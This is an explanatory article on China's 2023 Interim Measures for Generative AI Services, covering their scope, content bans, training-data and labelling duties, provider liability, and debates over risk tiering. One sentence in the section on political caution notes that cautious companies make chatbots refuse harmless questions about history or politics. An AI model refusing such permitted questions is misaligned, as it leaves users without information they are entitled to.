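# Zhao Peng's analysis of China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services

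## Who is Zhao Peng, and which rules did he analyse?

Zhao Peng (赵鹏) is an administrative lawyer at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. He studies risk regulation, which is how the state prevents or limits possible harms before they happen, often while the science is still uncertain. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Interim Measures), published in July 2023, were China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. They set duties for providers, meaning the organisations or people who offer such a service, including through a programming interface that connects the model to other companies' software.

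No text, title, date or publisher has been found for the commentary on these rules attributed to Zhao. The judgements on the rules that follow therefore belong to the writers named beside them, not to Zhao. The commentary may well exist. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that led the drafting, publishes expert commentaries (专家解读) along with new rules, and Zhao's could plausibly be among them. A commentary from that series would need to be read with some care, because the regulator chooses which opinions on its own rules to publish.

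### Zhao's career

Zhao earned his bachelor's degree in law in 2003 at the university where he went on to teach. He then earned a master's and a doctorate in law there, both of which the Petrie-Flom Center's *Peng Zhao* dates to 2009. The center, Harvard Law School's institute for health law and bioethics, hosted him as a visiting scholar in 2015–16. By then he was an associate professor and deputy dean of his university's Institute of Law-based Government, and had written more than a dozen articles on food law and the theory of risk regulation.

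He also sat on an expert panel for the revision of China's Food Safety Law, advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on its rules for laboratory animals, and ran two research projects funded by the central government. At Harvard he studied American food and drug law and wrote papers and newspaper commentaries on how China might improve its own. He became interested in the regulation of research on human subjects at a workshop there, and on his return he began a project on China's oversight of the life sciences. None of this work concerned software, so he probably came to generative AI from the regulation of food, drugs and laboratories, where the state has supervised risky products for much longer.

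His present rank is uncertain. Zhao gives the same institute as his affiliation in the undated journal article *惩罚性赔偿的行政法反思* ("Reflection on Punitive Damages from the Perspective of Administrative Law"). He is easy to confuse with another Zhao Peng, a toxicologist who has worked on the safety of food additives and is the subject of Peking University's *赵鹏*.

Risk regulation is meant to prevent harm. A food regulator, for example, caps the amount of an additive before anyone falls ill, whereas a court awards damages after a customer has been poisoned. The regulator usually has to choose the cap on incomplete evidence, perhaps from animal tests, and may set it so strictly that a harmless product is kept off the shelves or so loosely that people fall ill.

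The Interim Measures fit this pattern fairly well. Zou and Zhang, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe the Measures' aim as mitigating risks. The official press Q&A, preserved in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the risks the drafters had in mind: false information, infringement of personal information rights, weak data security, and bias and discrimination. But the officials describe these as problems the technology had already produced, so the rules are partly a response to known harms, not just a precaution against uncertain ones.

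### Who made the rules, and what rank they have

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released a draft for public comment on 11 April 2023 (the April draft). A CAC meeting approved the final version six weeks later, on 23 May, according to the order that opens the CAC's official text of the Interim Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The order is dated 10 July. The rules were published on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

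The CAC issued the April draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final text. Three of them are partly responsible for the growth of industry or science, which is not the CAC's main concern: the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy), the science ministry, and the ministry for industry and information technology. The other three were the police ministry, the education ministry, and the national regulator of radio and television.

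The Interim Measures are short, with 24 articles in five chapters. Their topics include the development and governance of the technology, standards for services, and inspection and legal liability, as Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun notes in a comparison of the two versions in *新法速递* ("New Law Express") (Cai, 2023).

In Chinese law, rules that ministries issue in their own name are called departmental rules (部门规章). They rank below the national legislature's statutes and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. A ministry cannot use them to add to anyone's duties without some basis in those higher texts. Article 1 of the Interim Measures names four statutes as its basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law.

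China has no dedicated AI statute that ranks above the Interim Measures. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The CAC has continued to make narrower rules. On 10 April 2026, it and four other agencies issued separate rules for AI services that imitate human companions, according to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation.

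### Which services fall under them

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. If the state has separate provisions on using such services for news publishing, film-making or the arts, those take precedence.

A chatbot open to anyone in China clearly falls under the rules. Their wording depends on where the public is, so they would also apply to a foreign company that offered the same chatbot to users in China.

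A hospital whose doctors use a language model to summarise patient notes, for example, seems to be exempt under Article 2. The article does not mention hospitals, but it exempts companies, research and educational institutions, "relevant professional institutions" and some others that develop or apply the technology without offering a generative AI service to the public in China. The hospital would still have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law when it handles patient records. The exemption would probably lapse if the hospital put the same model into an app where patients could ask about their symptoms.

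The exemption was new in July. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a word-by-word comparison from another law firm, shows that the April draft applied to those who "research, develop or use" generative AI products and serve the public in China. This could be read narrowly, which would already have excluded the hospital's tool because it doesn't serve the public, or broadly, which would have covered a laboratory as soon as it began building a model it meant to release. The final text drops research and development from the sentence on coverage and states who is exempt. It also drops "code" from the list of things a service might generate, which probably changes little because the list still ends with "other content".

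Lawyers for the industry welcomed the new wording. In a note titled *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), Duan, Cai and Jin of Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) expected it to greatly lighten the compliance burden while a model is still in development. They also thought it would reassure the many businesses that wanted to use generative AI for their own office work and had worried about the draft. The relief lasts only until launch for developers planning a public product.

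### Why the April draft changed

The narrower scope was part of a general loosening. On the day the Measures were published, Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called them much more supportive than expected. Cai found the clauses on providers' duties more restrained than before. Law firms that advise technology companies have some reason to present a new rule as manageable, but Fujio Kawashima of Kobe University, an academic without such clients, reads the change the same way. His paper, 川島 (2025), *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), describes the April draft as heavily weighted towards control, from development through to the finished service, and the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation.

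Even Article 1 reflects the agencies' move to ease the burden on companies, though less clearly. Of the four statutes it names, only the Science and Technology Progress Law was missing from the April draft. The article also gained a passage on safeguarding national security and the public interest, which kept the agencies' security aims explicit.

段 and colleagues attribute the changes to the draft to the public consultation, saying the drafters drew widely on the comments. The political climate had also changed. On 28 April 2023, seventeen days after the draft came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment that favours innovation, and attention to preventing risks. The official questions and answers list that instruction first among the grounds for the rules. The economy was recovering slowly from the pandemic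 restrictions, and the government was winding up a years-long crackdown on technology companies. Jia and Wang point out that the rules appeared one day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged those companies.

How much each of these factors mattered is guesswork. The consultation explains some specific edits well, especially the exemption for internal use, because businesses had asked for clarity on that point. The Politburo's instruction and the addition of the economic ministries as co-signatories seem to better explain why the whole text changed direction within three months.

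## What do the rules require of providers on content and training data?

The final July text's turn towards innovation shows in the wording of providers' duties. The April draft often required a result, such as accurate output, whereas the July text more often requires providers to take "effective measures" towards it. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call this a shift from outcome-based to conduct-based obligations. Under a conduct-based obligation, a provider is in breach only if its precautions were too weak, rather than whenever the result is bad.

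### Banned content and discrimination

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic ideals. It also bans output that incites people to subvert the state or split the country, promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred, is violent or obscene, or contains "false and harmful information". A user who deliberately gets a chatbot to write such content also breaks the rule, whereas the April draft put this duty only on providers.

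The ban remained outcome-based instead of becoming a conduct-based duty. Providers "must not" generate the listed content, and the article makes no exception for those who tried to prevent it. This may be why *A Red Flag*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, still counts outcome-based liability among the Measures' cautious features.

Cai's comparison of the two versions shows that the list became narrower in some places and wider in others. The drafters removed a catch-all ban on content that might disrupt the economic or social order. They also tied the list to content that statutes or administrative regulations already prohibit, which fits the limited power of ministries to create new duties. But they added bans on content that endangers national security or damages the country's image. The ban on damaging the country's image is very broad, and Article 4 offers no test for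 telling such damage from ordinary criticism of a policy.

The final rules treat honest mistakes more leniently than the April draft did. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", so a chatbot that gave the wrong year for a battle would have put its provider in breach. Article 4 now requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. A wrong date is no longer a breach in itself, though a medical chatbot would presumably need stronger checks than one that writes poems.

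The duty to prevent discrimination also governs providers' conduct. They must take effective measures when they design algorithms, choose training data, build and refine the model, and run the service. The protected grounds are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. For example, the provider of a tool that drafts job references should probably check whether it describes men and women with the same career differently. The drafters added health to the list and dropped race as a separate ground. They also dropped a clause that forbade discriminatory output based on a user's race, nationality or sex.

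### Training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and Article 7 of the Measures covers both. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. In the second stage, which the Measures call optimisation training, developers refine the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

The clause on training data first requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other companies build products on, and the April draft of this clause did not mention them. A start-up that adapts another company's model therefore has to consider the source of that model as well as the sources of its own data. Providers must also respect others' intellectual property. If the data include personal information, providers need the person's consent or another legal basis for using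 it.

Consent is hard to obtain at this scale because a collection of web pages may name millions of people, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. The journal article *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* ("The Challenge of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Personal Information Protection and Its Risk Regulation", 2024) adds that large models are "black boxes", which makes it difficult for developers to follow the rule of informed consent. Chinese law allows companies to process information that is already public within a "reasonable scope", but the article argues that model training probably falls outside it. It proposes adjusting the rules on consent and public information. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* ("Legal Risks and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence") also proposes looser rules, with wider fair use of copyrighted and personal data, because a model's performance depends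 on the size and quality of its training set. Both proposals would help developers but somewhat weaken protections for the people whose work or details are in the data.

The April draft required providers to be able to guarantee that their training data were authentic, accurate, objective and diverse. The final Article 7 instead requires them to take effective measures to raise data quality and strengthen those four properties.

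Hardly any developer could have met the first version's requirement to guarantee that training data was accurate and objective. Sun and Zeng consider such a guarantee practically impossible because models rely so heavily on material from the internet. Nobody can check billions of pages one by one, and a diverse collection will include novels, arguments and outdated science, much of which is neither accurate nor objective. Even perfect data would not guarantee good output, because a model combines what it has learned in new ways and can produce a false statement that appears nowhere in its training data. Under the final text, a provider can defend itself by showing how it chose, sampled and filtered its sources.

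"Effective" is vague, so providers have had to look to technical standards for its meaning. China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) was already planning three standards on generative AI while the agencies were finishing the Measures. Under its February 2024 guidance, TC260-003, providers should assess a source before collecting data from it and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. This is less strict than requiring a guarantee, because some bad material can still get through.

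Article 8 covers data labelling, in which people annotate examples for the model to learn from, for example by marking which of two answers is better. Providers must write clear and workable labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work. The final text is stricter than the draft because it also requires providers to assess labelling quality and supervise the labellers. Providers can control labelling much more easily than web data because they commission the work themselves.

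### User data, complaints and marking

Article 11 of the Interim Measures requires providers to protect users' inputs and usage records. Providers must not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share material that identifies a user. They must also respond to people who ask to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information.

The April draft banned providers from profiling users based on their inputs and habits. The final Measures dropped this ban, and Sun and Zeng infer that providers now have more freedom to profile users. For example, a company might guess from questions about nappies that a user has a baby and choose advertisements accordingly, though it would still have to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law. The final Measures also narrowed the duty in Article 10 to prevent over-reliance on the service, so that it now covers only minors.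 The same article requires providers to publish the service's intended users, settings and purposes.

Article 15 requires providers to set up an accessible channel for user complaints, publish how they handle complaints and how long a reply will take, and report back on the result. The article itself sets no time limit.

Article 12 requires providers to mark generated images, video and similar content so that people can tell where it came from. It leaves the details to the CAC's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for software that generates or alters media. More detailed rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), took effect on 1 September 2025.

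The 2025 rules require two kinds of mark. People can see or hear the first kind, such as a line of text beside an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The second kind is hidden in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible mark. The provider may agree if it has made the user's own marking duties clear, and it must then keep a record for at least six months.

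The rules also apply to platforms where people share the content. If a social media site finds the hidden mark in an uploaded video, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the mark is missing but the uploader says the video is AI-generated, the site labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the site detects signs of AI generation, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content.

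These fallbacks matter because hidden marks are easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, does not keep the original file's metadata. Seven months after the marking rules took effect, a Renmin University law school report by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* ("Challenges of Generative AI for Online Content Governance and Responses"), still listed identifying generated content as a challenge.

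### When a chatbot produces banned text

If a user asks a public chatbot for an essay on a historical conflict and the answer includes a passage promoting hatred of an ethnic minority, Article 4 bans that passage. The provider's duties under Article 14 begin when it discovers the passage, perhaps through its own monitoring or a user's complaint.

The provider must promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, and remove it. In practice it might block the prompt and close variants of it, disable any public link to the answer, and delete the text from the user's stored conversation. It must then correct the underlying problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If the user was trying to produce propaganda, the provider must also act against the user, with steps ranging from a warning to ending the service. It must keep records of this and report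 it too.

Correcting the model is the hardest step because the provider can't find and delete a banned paragraph the way a website operator can. The model computes each new answer from billions of numerical settings, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt might produce ninety-nine harmless essays and one hateful one. Further training on better examples makes the hateful passage less likely, but a user who words the request differently may still get it.

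The April draft required a provider whose model produced a bad output to filter the content and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again. A provider that had retrained its model diligently could still have broken this rule if similar text appeared in the fourth month. Article 14 of the final Measures drops both the deadline and the requirement that the content never recur.

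The official text still requires providers to make corrections, as well as to stop, remove and report illegal content. It names optimisation training as one means of correction, and the phrase "measures such as" probably allows others, perhaps a better filter. Sun and Zeng leave out correction when they describe the remaining duty, so they understate it.

Article 14 also covers only "illegal content", whereas the draft's duty covered any output that failed to meet the rules, including inaccurate output. The Measures do not define "illegal content", but Sun and Zeng think it probably means the content that Article 4 bans. Article 14 is stricter in one respect, because it requires providers to report such content to the authorities and the draft did not.

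The duty in Article 14 begins only on discovery, so it doesn't help people who read a passage before anyone noticed the problem. Guo Jianan (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* ("Content Safety Risks of Generative AI"), attributes content risks partly to the opacity of the models and the difficulty of controlling what they generate. Guo recommends security audits of algorithms and a shift from reacting to harm towards preventing it. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* suggests continuous feedback on output, based on "constitutional AI", a method in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers against written principles. Either idea would complement Article 14, though neither could make a model's output fully predictable.

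### Who is responsible for the output?

Article 9 gives providers the responsibility of a "producer of online information content". The term comes from the CAC's 2019 rules, which distinguish producers from the platforms that carry content and from the platforms' users. Under those rules, a newspaper that publishes an article online is a producer, and a forum where readers discuss it is a platform.

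A chatbot provider does not fit either role neatly. It built or chose the system that wrote the text, but the user requested the text and the provider may never have seen it. The April draft used a new, undefined term, "generated content producer". Sun and Zeng find the final wording slightly clearer because it refers to an existing category, but they still think the extent of the responsibility is uncertain. Article 9 also requires a service agreement between the provider and each registered user. They think a provider cannot use this agreement to pass all its liability to the user.

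Qin Ruibiao (2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* ("Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models"), objects more broadly that the Measures rely on tools from an earlier period of AI, including platform responsibility and algorithmic transparency. Those tools suited systems that one company built for one purpose, but a large model can do many things, including some its developers did not plan, and other companies build their own applications on it.

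The chatbot in the example might belong to a travel company that rents its model from a developer through a programming interface. The travel company is a provider, and the developer may be one too because it offers the model through that interface. The travel company can block and delete the hateful answer, but it probably can't retrain the model. The developer can, but it may never see the conversation. Article 14 places all of these duties on "the provider" and does not divide them.

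The first part of the objection is that responsibility for output suits large models badly. The best published reply comes from the legal scholar Li Aijun in *财经三人谈* ("Three Views on Finance", 2023), a set of commentaries on the news site Huanqiu. Li reads Article 14 as something like a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. On this view, the law requires a provider to act properly once it finds illegal content, but doesn't require its model to be perfect.

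Li's reading explains the changes since April well and would make Article 9 much less harsh, but it goes beyond the text. Article 14 lists what a provider must do but does not exempt a provider who complies from a penalty for the original output, so a company would be unwise to rely on Li's reading.

A safe harbour also doesn't settle which company has to do the work. Yu Fei, a vice-president of Zhao's university, told a Beijing forum in late 2026 that innovators' legal responsibility should match their conduct and their ability to control the outcome, according to the Beijing News's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) ("How Can the Rule of Law Safeguard AI Development?"). Applied to the travel chatbot, this principle would make the developer responsible for training data and retraining, and the travel company for filters, complaints and dealing with users. The division would be less clear if the travel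 company had retrained the model on its own data before the hateful answer appeared.

Yu was describing what future legislation should do. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would also give the makers of foundation models their own duties, as Legal 500 notes, but it has no legal effect. In April 2026, the Renmin report still listed how to allocate responsibility for harmful content as an open problem. Until the agencies or the legislature settle it, the developer and the travel company will probably have to divide the work by contract, without knowing whether a regulator would accept the division.

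## Do the rules balance development against risk?

Article 3 sets out the general policy that partly determines how strictly a regulator would treat the travel company or its model developer. The official text gives development and security equal weight, and calls for supervision that is both "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) and tiered (分类分级). "Inclusive and prudent" is an established Chinese policy phrase for giving a new industry room to develop while guarding against serious harm. Under tiered supervision, duties vary by type of service and level of risk.

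### Acting too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that regulators know little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to shape. By the time they know more, companies and users may depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. *How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative Artificial Intelligence Regulation?* (2025) argues that current approaches handle this badly, because rule-making lags behind new models and older tools fail to predict their risks. The article proposes making the inclusive and prudent formula more substantial with clear duties, room for trial and error, public participation, and review.

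The April draft shows what might have been lost if the rules had been too strict. China Daily (2023) wrote during the consultation that the draft was likely to impose heavy transaction and social costs on the AI industry. A start-up that had to guarantee the accuracy of its training data might have given up. Such losses are easy to overlook because a service that never opened draws no complaints, unlike one that harms people.

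Zhao's earlier work touches on this problem, though not on generative AI. In his 2013 chapter *风险、不确定性与风险预防原则* ("Risk, Uncertainty and the Precautionary Principle"), he quotes a warning from a European Commission paper on precaution against measures that are out of proportion to the protection wanted or that aim to remove risk completely. Quoting the warning does not prove that Zhao agreed with it.

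Zhao's undated article on punitive damages, *惩罚性赔偿的行政法反思*, gives his own view of how regulation can fail. He argues that China relied heavily on administrative regulation, that regulatory failures led to many public accidents, and that punitive damages were largely a response. These damages exceed the victim's actual loss, which encourages private people to help enforce the rules by suing. But they also lead to excessive lawsuits, and Zhao wants them to complement administrative penalties without duplicating them. He was therefore worried about both weak and excessive enforcement, at least in that field.

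### Matching the tool to the risk

In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化* (2025) ("On Bringing Tiered Risk Regulation under the Rule of Law"), Song Hualin of Nankai University bases the legal theory behind tiering on proportionality. A measure must help to achieve a legitimate aim, do less harm than equally effective alternatives, and not do more harm than the aim justifies. The state also has too few inspectors to watch everything, so it should concentrate them where the danger is greatest.

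Song's examples include China's law on animal diseases. For the mildest class of disease, local government organises prevention and treatment. For the middle class, it may isolate or cull animals and restrict their movement, as needed. Officials must seal off the affected area only for the most dangerous class, and even then Song would avoid indiscriminate closures if officials can trace how the disease spreads.

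The same reasoning applies to the choice of legal tool. Licences and bans suit high risks because they let the state stop an activity before it causes harm. For low risks, Song prefers public disclosure or filing, in which a company sends the regulator information for its records. Companies should mostly regulate themselves where the risk is lower still. Local AI regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen already favour disclosure for products of medium and low risk.

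Song wants the legislature to set the framework for grading, especially where a higher grade restricts people's rights, and wants agencies to fill in the details as the science changes. Song also wants experts and the public to take part, because deciding how safe is safe enough involves values as well as facts. Song cites Zhao's 2018 book *风险社会的行政法回应* ("Administrative Law's Response to the Risk Society") to argue that rational analysis can hardly settle such disputes. This second-hand link is the closest one between Zhao's work and the theory of tiering.

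Song acknowledges that the theory has limits. The chosen indicators may measure risk badly, and regulators may neglect whatever they have graded as low risk. For instance, a chatbot that makes each user slightly more isolated might look harmless in any single conversation but do considerable damage across millions of them. Song also sees a tension between grading and cooperative regulation, in which the state shares the work of regulating with companies and others.

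### What the Measures grade

Article 17 sets out the clearest tier in the Interim Measures. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise the public must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The April draft required both procedures of every generative AI service offered to the public, so the final text narrowed their scope.

Both procedures predate the Interim Measures. Kawashima traces the security assessment to the CAC's 2018 rules on services such as blogs and chat. Those rules aimed to stop harmful information from spreading and mobilisation from getting out of control. Algorithm filing comes from the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. A general chatbot open to everyone would probably fall under Article 17, while a travel company's booking assistant might not.

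This way of sorting services leaves out many risks. A medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose could badly hurt a few thousand people without influencing public opinion, and Article 17 would not necessarily put it in the stricter tier. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* finds that no Chinese regulation has formally set out a risk-based framework, and infers that the government's top priority is to keep control of information. Article 17's focus on public opinion fits that inference well.

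Filing is also an odd choice by Song's standard, because it is supposed to be the light option and here it applies to the upper tier. It may be heavier in practice. Kawashima cites February 2023 press reports that companies had to report to regulators before launching a service like ChatGPT, and thinks the Measures absorbed this informal requirement. A filing that a company must complete before launching works much like a licence, particularly as Article 17 sets no criteria for passing the security assessment.

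Article 16 leaves most of the risk grading to later rules. It requires the national authorities to write tiered rules or guidelines for generative AI in particular sectors, using methods of supervision suited to innovation. But it sets no deadline and doesn't specify the risk levels or the factors that should determine them. The Biosafety Law, by comparison, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk according to the danger to public health, industry and agriculture, and the environment. Applying Song's theory would mean setting similar risk levels and criteria for generative AI in a statute.

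Leaving the grades open is defensible, because in July 2023 nobody knew which uses of generative AI would turn out to be dangerous. Sector rules can also develop from experience, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, where they describe how local pilot projects for self-driving cars and financial AI led to national standards. This works best when a pilot can contain the damage, as a trial of driverless cars in one district can. It works less well for a public chatbot, which is available to the whole country on its first day.

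### Support, inspection and penalties

Articles 5 and 6 contain most of the support for industry. Article 5 encourages new applications and cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies, including on risk prevention. Article 6 supports home-grown algorithms, chips and software, shared computing power, and public platforms for training data. It also calls for the orderly opening of government data, which could ease the shortage of lawful, good-quality training data described earlier.

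However, these articles use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote". They give no agency a budget or a deadline, and a developer could hardly rely on them to challenge a refusal of access to public data. Kawashima notes that similar phrases in the April draft, such as "secure and trustworthy" software, often indicate a preference for domestic products when they appear in Chinese policy documents. The support may therefore be intended as much to reduce dependence on foreign technology as to help AI companies in general.

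Article 19 gives inspectors considerable access. Providers must explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and must supply technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The article sets no inspection schedule and no rule on which providers to inspect first.

Song's article suggests how to fill that gap. The Dutch food safety authority inspects businesses every two years if they comply fully and every year if they have one or two violations. In December 2024 the General Office of China's State Council told ministries to set up graded inspection systems in their own fields by June 2025. A similar scheme for AI could spare careful providers repeated inspections, though a provider's clean record would be weak evidence about a new model.

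The final Measures, issued in July, set lighter penalties than the April draft. Under the draft, a provider that refused to correct a violation, or committed a serious one, risked suspension or termination of its service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 21 of the final text dropped both the fine and termination, as PwC China (2023) noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* ("The Interim Measures Are Formally in Place"). Where no statute or administrative regulation provides a penalty, the authorities now start with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious.

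The change matters less than it seems, because Article 21 first directs the authorities to existing laws that carry their own fines, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's previous year's turnover for serious violations. The draft's fine would have been trivial for a large technology company anyway. Suspension is probably the greater threat, since a chatbot that goes offline for two months may lose its users to a competitor.

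### The case that the rules are too lenient

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI rules look strict but do little to protect the public. She sees the state's leniency as strategic and says it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The drawback is regulatory lag, in which dangers build up faster than the rules change, and she warns that this could end in accidents or even disasters.

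The text of the Measures supports her argument. Article 17 grades services by their influence over public opinion, and the final version dropped the April draft's strictest duties. None of the articles discussed here requires a developer to test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Because the Measures cover only services offered to the public, they would not apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for its own use.

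The best reply is that the Measures are only one layer of protection, since Chinese authorities can act firmly against the misuse of AI without them. Cao (2026) reports that a Shanghai court gave two people prison terms of four years and 18 months for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit, and that they appealed. Police in Jiangsu also detained a man accused of using AI to invent a story about the punishment of two officials.

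But the Chinese state has long policed obscenity and rumours about officials, so these cases show little about how it would handle an unsafe medical chatbot or a model that helped hackers. The reply therefore only partly answers Zhang. Her prediction of disasters is harder to assess, because a lack of serious accidents so far could mean either that the leniency was harmless or that the danger is still growing.

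### The case that political caution holds developers back

*A Red Flag* interprets the same rules in nearly the opposite way, as a cautious decision to slow generative AI in China, mainly for internal political reasons. The note describes this as a benefit, because a slower China might ease an international race in which countries compete by lowering their safety standards.

The institutional history gives some support to the political part of this reading. Kawashima describes the CAC as the government arm of a Communist Party propaganda body, responsible mainly for managing online opinion, and thinks this task shaped the April draft more than industrial policy did. Some controls also operate outside the published rules. Regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 to stop offering ChatGPT on their platforms, and Apple removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its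 Chinese store that August. Kawashima believes an informal ban on foreign services continues, although the Measures seem to allow for them.

The ban on foreign services removes competitors for domestic developers. Their burden comes from content liability, because no developer can be sure its model will never produce something Article 4 bans. A cautious company will make its chatbot refuse harmless questions about history or politics, and a small one may struggle to pay for filters and reviewers.

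The industry's record since 2023 is the best evidence against the claim that the Measures slowed it down. Baidu's chatbot had reached 300 million users by mid-2024, according to press reports that Kawashima cites. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model widely judged comparable to OpenAI's o1. Chinese AI might have grown faster without the rules, but these successes make it hard to believe that the Measures seriously slowed the industry.

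The two criticisms are compatible because the Measures are strict about political content and fairly relaxed about most other dangers. A developer can find them burdensome while a patient using a medical chatbot gets little protection. Moving the whole system towards "development" or "security" would not fix this. A better balance would probably loosen the vaguest content bans and add duties for services that can cause physical or financial harm.

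### What regulators and scholars have added since

The rules on human-like AI companions, published in draft by the CAC for comment in late 2025 and issued in April 2026, are the clearest later example of supervision by category. Companion services deserve separate treatment because users may become attached to them and tell them things they would tell nobody else, a risk that a test based on public opinion would largely miss. The rules show that agencies can act on a new danger without waiting for a statute, but they came almost three years after the Interim Measures, which is some evidence of the lag that Zhang describes.

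The legislature has also revised the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Cao reports that the revised law supports basic AI research while strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Article 21 of the Measures uses that law's penalties, so tougher penalties in the law would apply to generative AI providers without any change to the Measures.

A general AI law has proved much harder to produce. The State Council put one in its legislative plan for 2023, and on 15 August that year, the day the Measures took effect, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of a model law. Another group of scholars published a rival draft in March 2024, and the second version of the model law followed in April. According to the introduction to a 2024 symposium, *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), most scholars by then wanted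 faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules.

That disagreement continued into 2026. Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, told Cao that the current rules are scattered and lack coordinated oversight. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, warned in the same article that trying to write perfect rules at an early stage is unrealistic and could stifle the technology. Both can be right if the law sets a method for grading risks and leaves the grades to rules that agencies can revise, much as Song proposes.

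Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, suggested one such method in September 2026. According to Chen Bin's report in China Science Daily, *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts Discuss How to Solve the Legal Problems of the AI Era"), Li called for a basic AI law to come sooner and for regulators to identify risk by both setting and capability. A modest medical chatbot could then rank as high-risk because of where people use it, and so could a very powerful model, even if its developer never released it to the public. The Interim Measures cannot reliably place either in a stricter tier.
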